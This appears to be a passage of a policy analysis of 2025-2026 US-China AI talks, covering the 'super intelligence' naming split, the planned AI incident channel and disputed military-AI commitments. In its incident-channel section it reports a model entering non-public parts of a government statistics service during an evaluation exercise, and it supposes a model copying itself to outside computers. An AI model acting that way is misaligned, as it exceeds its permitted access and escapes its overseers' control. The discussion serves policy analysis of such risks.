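The Geneva meeting had no official follow-up for more than two years. According to aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal discussions of AI risks between that meeting and Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented the result as a trade deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American chip companies.

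During that visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a plan for a "protocol" on AI to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but it gave no agenda.

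The two glossaries classify Bessent's topic, terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, differently. Li Qiang's entry includes it under loss of control, while the American entry doesn't. This difference evidently didn't stop the governments from putting the danger on their agenda, and they could discuss it without giving it a name.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

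At that meeting, the Americans proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. They kept their export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving these out probably made agreement easier, but it excluded the AI issue on which the two governments disagree most openly.

### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

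Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the Friday, and the Chinese government published its own on the Saturday. The passages on AI match almost clause for clause but use different names for the technology. The wording below follows The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) for the American text and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) for the Chinese government's English version.

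| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American wording came from Trump, who dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. He had said that all US documents would use "super intelligence" instead, and he used the term at the United Nations that month. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

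Chinese officials haven't behaved as though they agreed. Their text uses "AI" throughout, and Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) had 人工智能事件, "artificial intelligence incidents", in its headline. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman still referred to the "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". In November, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted to guard against the risks of "artificial intelligence", while Trump wanted to cooperate on "super intelligence". Xinhua seems willing to attribute the phrase to Trump but not to use it as its own.

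The difference could cause confusion because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who knew only that meaning might think an "SI incident" had to involve such a system, and so not expect a warning about an ordinary chatbot or coding agent. However, Trump's officials use the phrase for AI in general, and the two texts are so similar that the negotiators must have known they were describing the same talks. The harm is probably small as long as both sides remember where the phrase came from.

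"Strategic stability" is a more troublesome phrase in these texts. Both governments want a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", and the White House had already used the phrase in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) after the Beijing summit. The American glossary's narrow definition covers only the incentive to attack first, but the leaders clearly mean more. When Xi described the relationship in November, he went on to discuss trade, drugs, online fraud and illegal immigration.

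The White House has adopted a meaning of "strategic stability" much closer to the broad usage that had puzzled American nuclear experts in their Chinese colleagues. The American experts' glossary would exclude this meaning, so an American official who looked up the term there before the next summit would misunderstand the president's policy.

### The incident channel

Both governments use the word "incident", but neither has publicly defined it. This matters more than the disagreement over "super intelligence", because an official will have to decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

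The original American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House text has no such limit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

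In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He described the wider dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

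EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

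A recent case shows how this could happen. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records.

Suppose the service had been Chinese. Washington might consider the event a software problem that OpenAI had already fixed, and the American glossary would support this view if engineers could have stopped the model at any time. A Chinese expert using Li's definition would probably call it a loss of control and expect a warning. Without one, Chinese security staff would see only that computers in the United States had broken into a government system, and they could reasonably suspect American spies.

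Bessent's phrase about each country's own models is also hard to apply because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, it isn't clear whether Beijing would be responsible for the alert, and Beijing might not know about the attack. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

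Prompt warnings also depend on companies. A government can't report what a developer hasn't noticed, as the delay over Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. The public descriptions of the channel don't explain how quickly a company would have to inform its government.

The two governments could avoid some of this by leaving "control" out of the threshold and agreeing to report any case in which a model from one country breaks into or damages something in the other without its government's approval. This rule would cover the imagined Chinese version of the OpenAI case under either glossary. It would miss a model that had copied itself to outside computers but not yet harmed anyone, which is when a warning would be most useful. A short list of examples that includes this case might work better than a definition.

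Even a clear threshold wouldn't make the alerts believable, as the exercise in Jack Shanahan's group suggested. Officials would also need to agree on what evidence to include with an alert, such as logs of what the model did, but companies may be reluctant to give those logs to a rival government.

### The November meeting

Each government had promised another exchange on AI around November. According to The Korea Times, this seemed to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, a definition of "incident" or the opening of the channel.

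Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders were apparently content to agree first and leave the definition for later, whereas the experts had decided early in their own talks that they couldn't understand each other's positions without definitions.

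Bessent announced a larger result the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This could be a big step beyond Lima, which had covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in several ways in the same interview:

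- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules would restrict very different weapons. The loitering munition discussed earlier chooses which vehicle to attack and strikes without approval. Under the first version, the army might need a person to approve that choice. Under the last version, a general could order the operation and then let hundreds of these munitions choose their own targets, because a human had been involved in the launch. That version would hardly change what the Pentagon's current directive allows.

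Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention any agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi calling for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't specify weapons or present this as a joint commitment. By contrast, both governments reported the nuclear point after Lima. So far the evidence for the military agreement is mainly Bessent's description, so it would be unwise to treat the agreement as a settled rule.

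### Economic officials and weapons experts

The first glossary was mostly about weapons, and many of the American experts in the dialogue had worked in defence. The officials who met in New York were responsible for trade and finance, and an entry on the chain of decision in an attack isn't much help to a Treasury secretary trying to stop criminals from misusing a chatbot.

The later glossary entries fit the official agenda better. "Loss of control", "AI controllability" and "catastrophic risk" could help officials decide which incidents to report, and the American definition of unintentional escalation describes what the channel is supposed to prevent. But there is no public sign that the negotiators have used any of these entries.

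The governments also plan to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an American drone's software attacked a Chinese boat by mistake, officers might use the military line rather than the AI channel, but the public texts don't specify which would apply. The weapons entries could be more useful in drafting the military memorandum than in the AI talks.

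Some proposals from people in the dialogue resemble what the governments later put on their agenda. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian recommended four narrow kinds of cooperation: technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on AI risks, discussions of terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. By November, Bessent expected the governments to compare how they test models and had confirmed plans for a channel to communicate about incidents. He hadn't mentioned terminology or exercises.

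This is weak evidence of influence, because others were suggesting similar ideas and Bessent could have thought of a hotline without a track-two meeting. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also recommended incident reporting that week, and American officials had the Cold War hotline with Moscow as a model. Brookings had asked in April 2024 which channels the governments should use to clarify their intentions, but only about deepfake videos that start in one country and spread to the other.

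### What the two governments could realistically do

According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warned that distrust could make even this difficult. Testing seems the most promising subject for such exchanges. Chinese officials should have their own methods to compare with American ones, judging by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer's account of how quickly China planned to implement its AI safety framework.

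Both governments have also made clear what they won't accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Cai thought China would reject any arrangement that made it follow rules the United States had written alone. On 28 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach more than China's own. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman didn't answer directly but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

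Export controls could also complicate the talks. The United States tightened access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to address the risks of AI escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Li's entry on loss of control also mentions these two risks together. An American negotiator who had read the entry would at least not be surprised to hear Chinese officials defend an export restriction as a way to keep AI under control.

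The two governments would probably find it easier to agree on when to use the incident channel than on autonomous weapons, since both benefit from knowing that an intrusion was an accident. Trying to reach that agreement would also test whether comparing definitions helps officials as well as experts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could instruct their officials to decide which incidents warrant an alert and name the people who will answer it.
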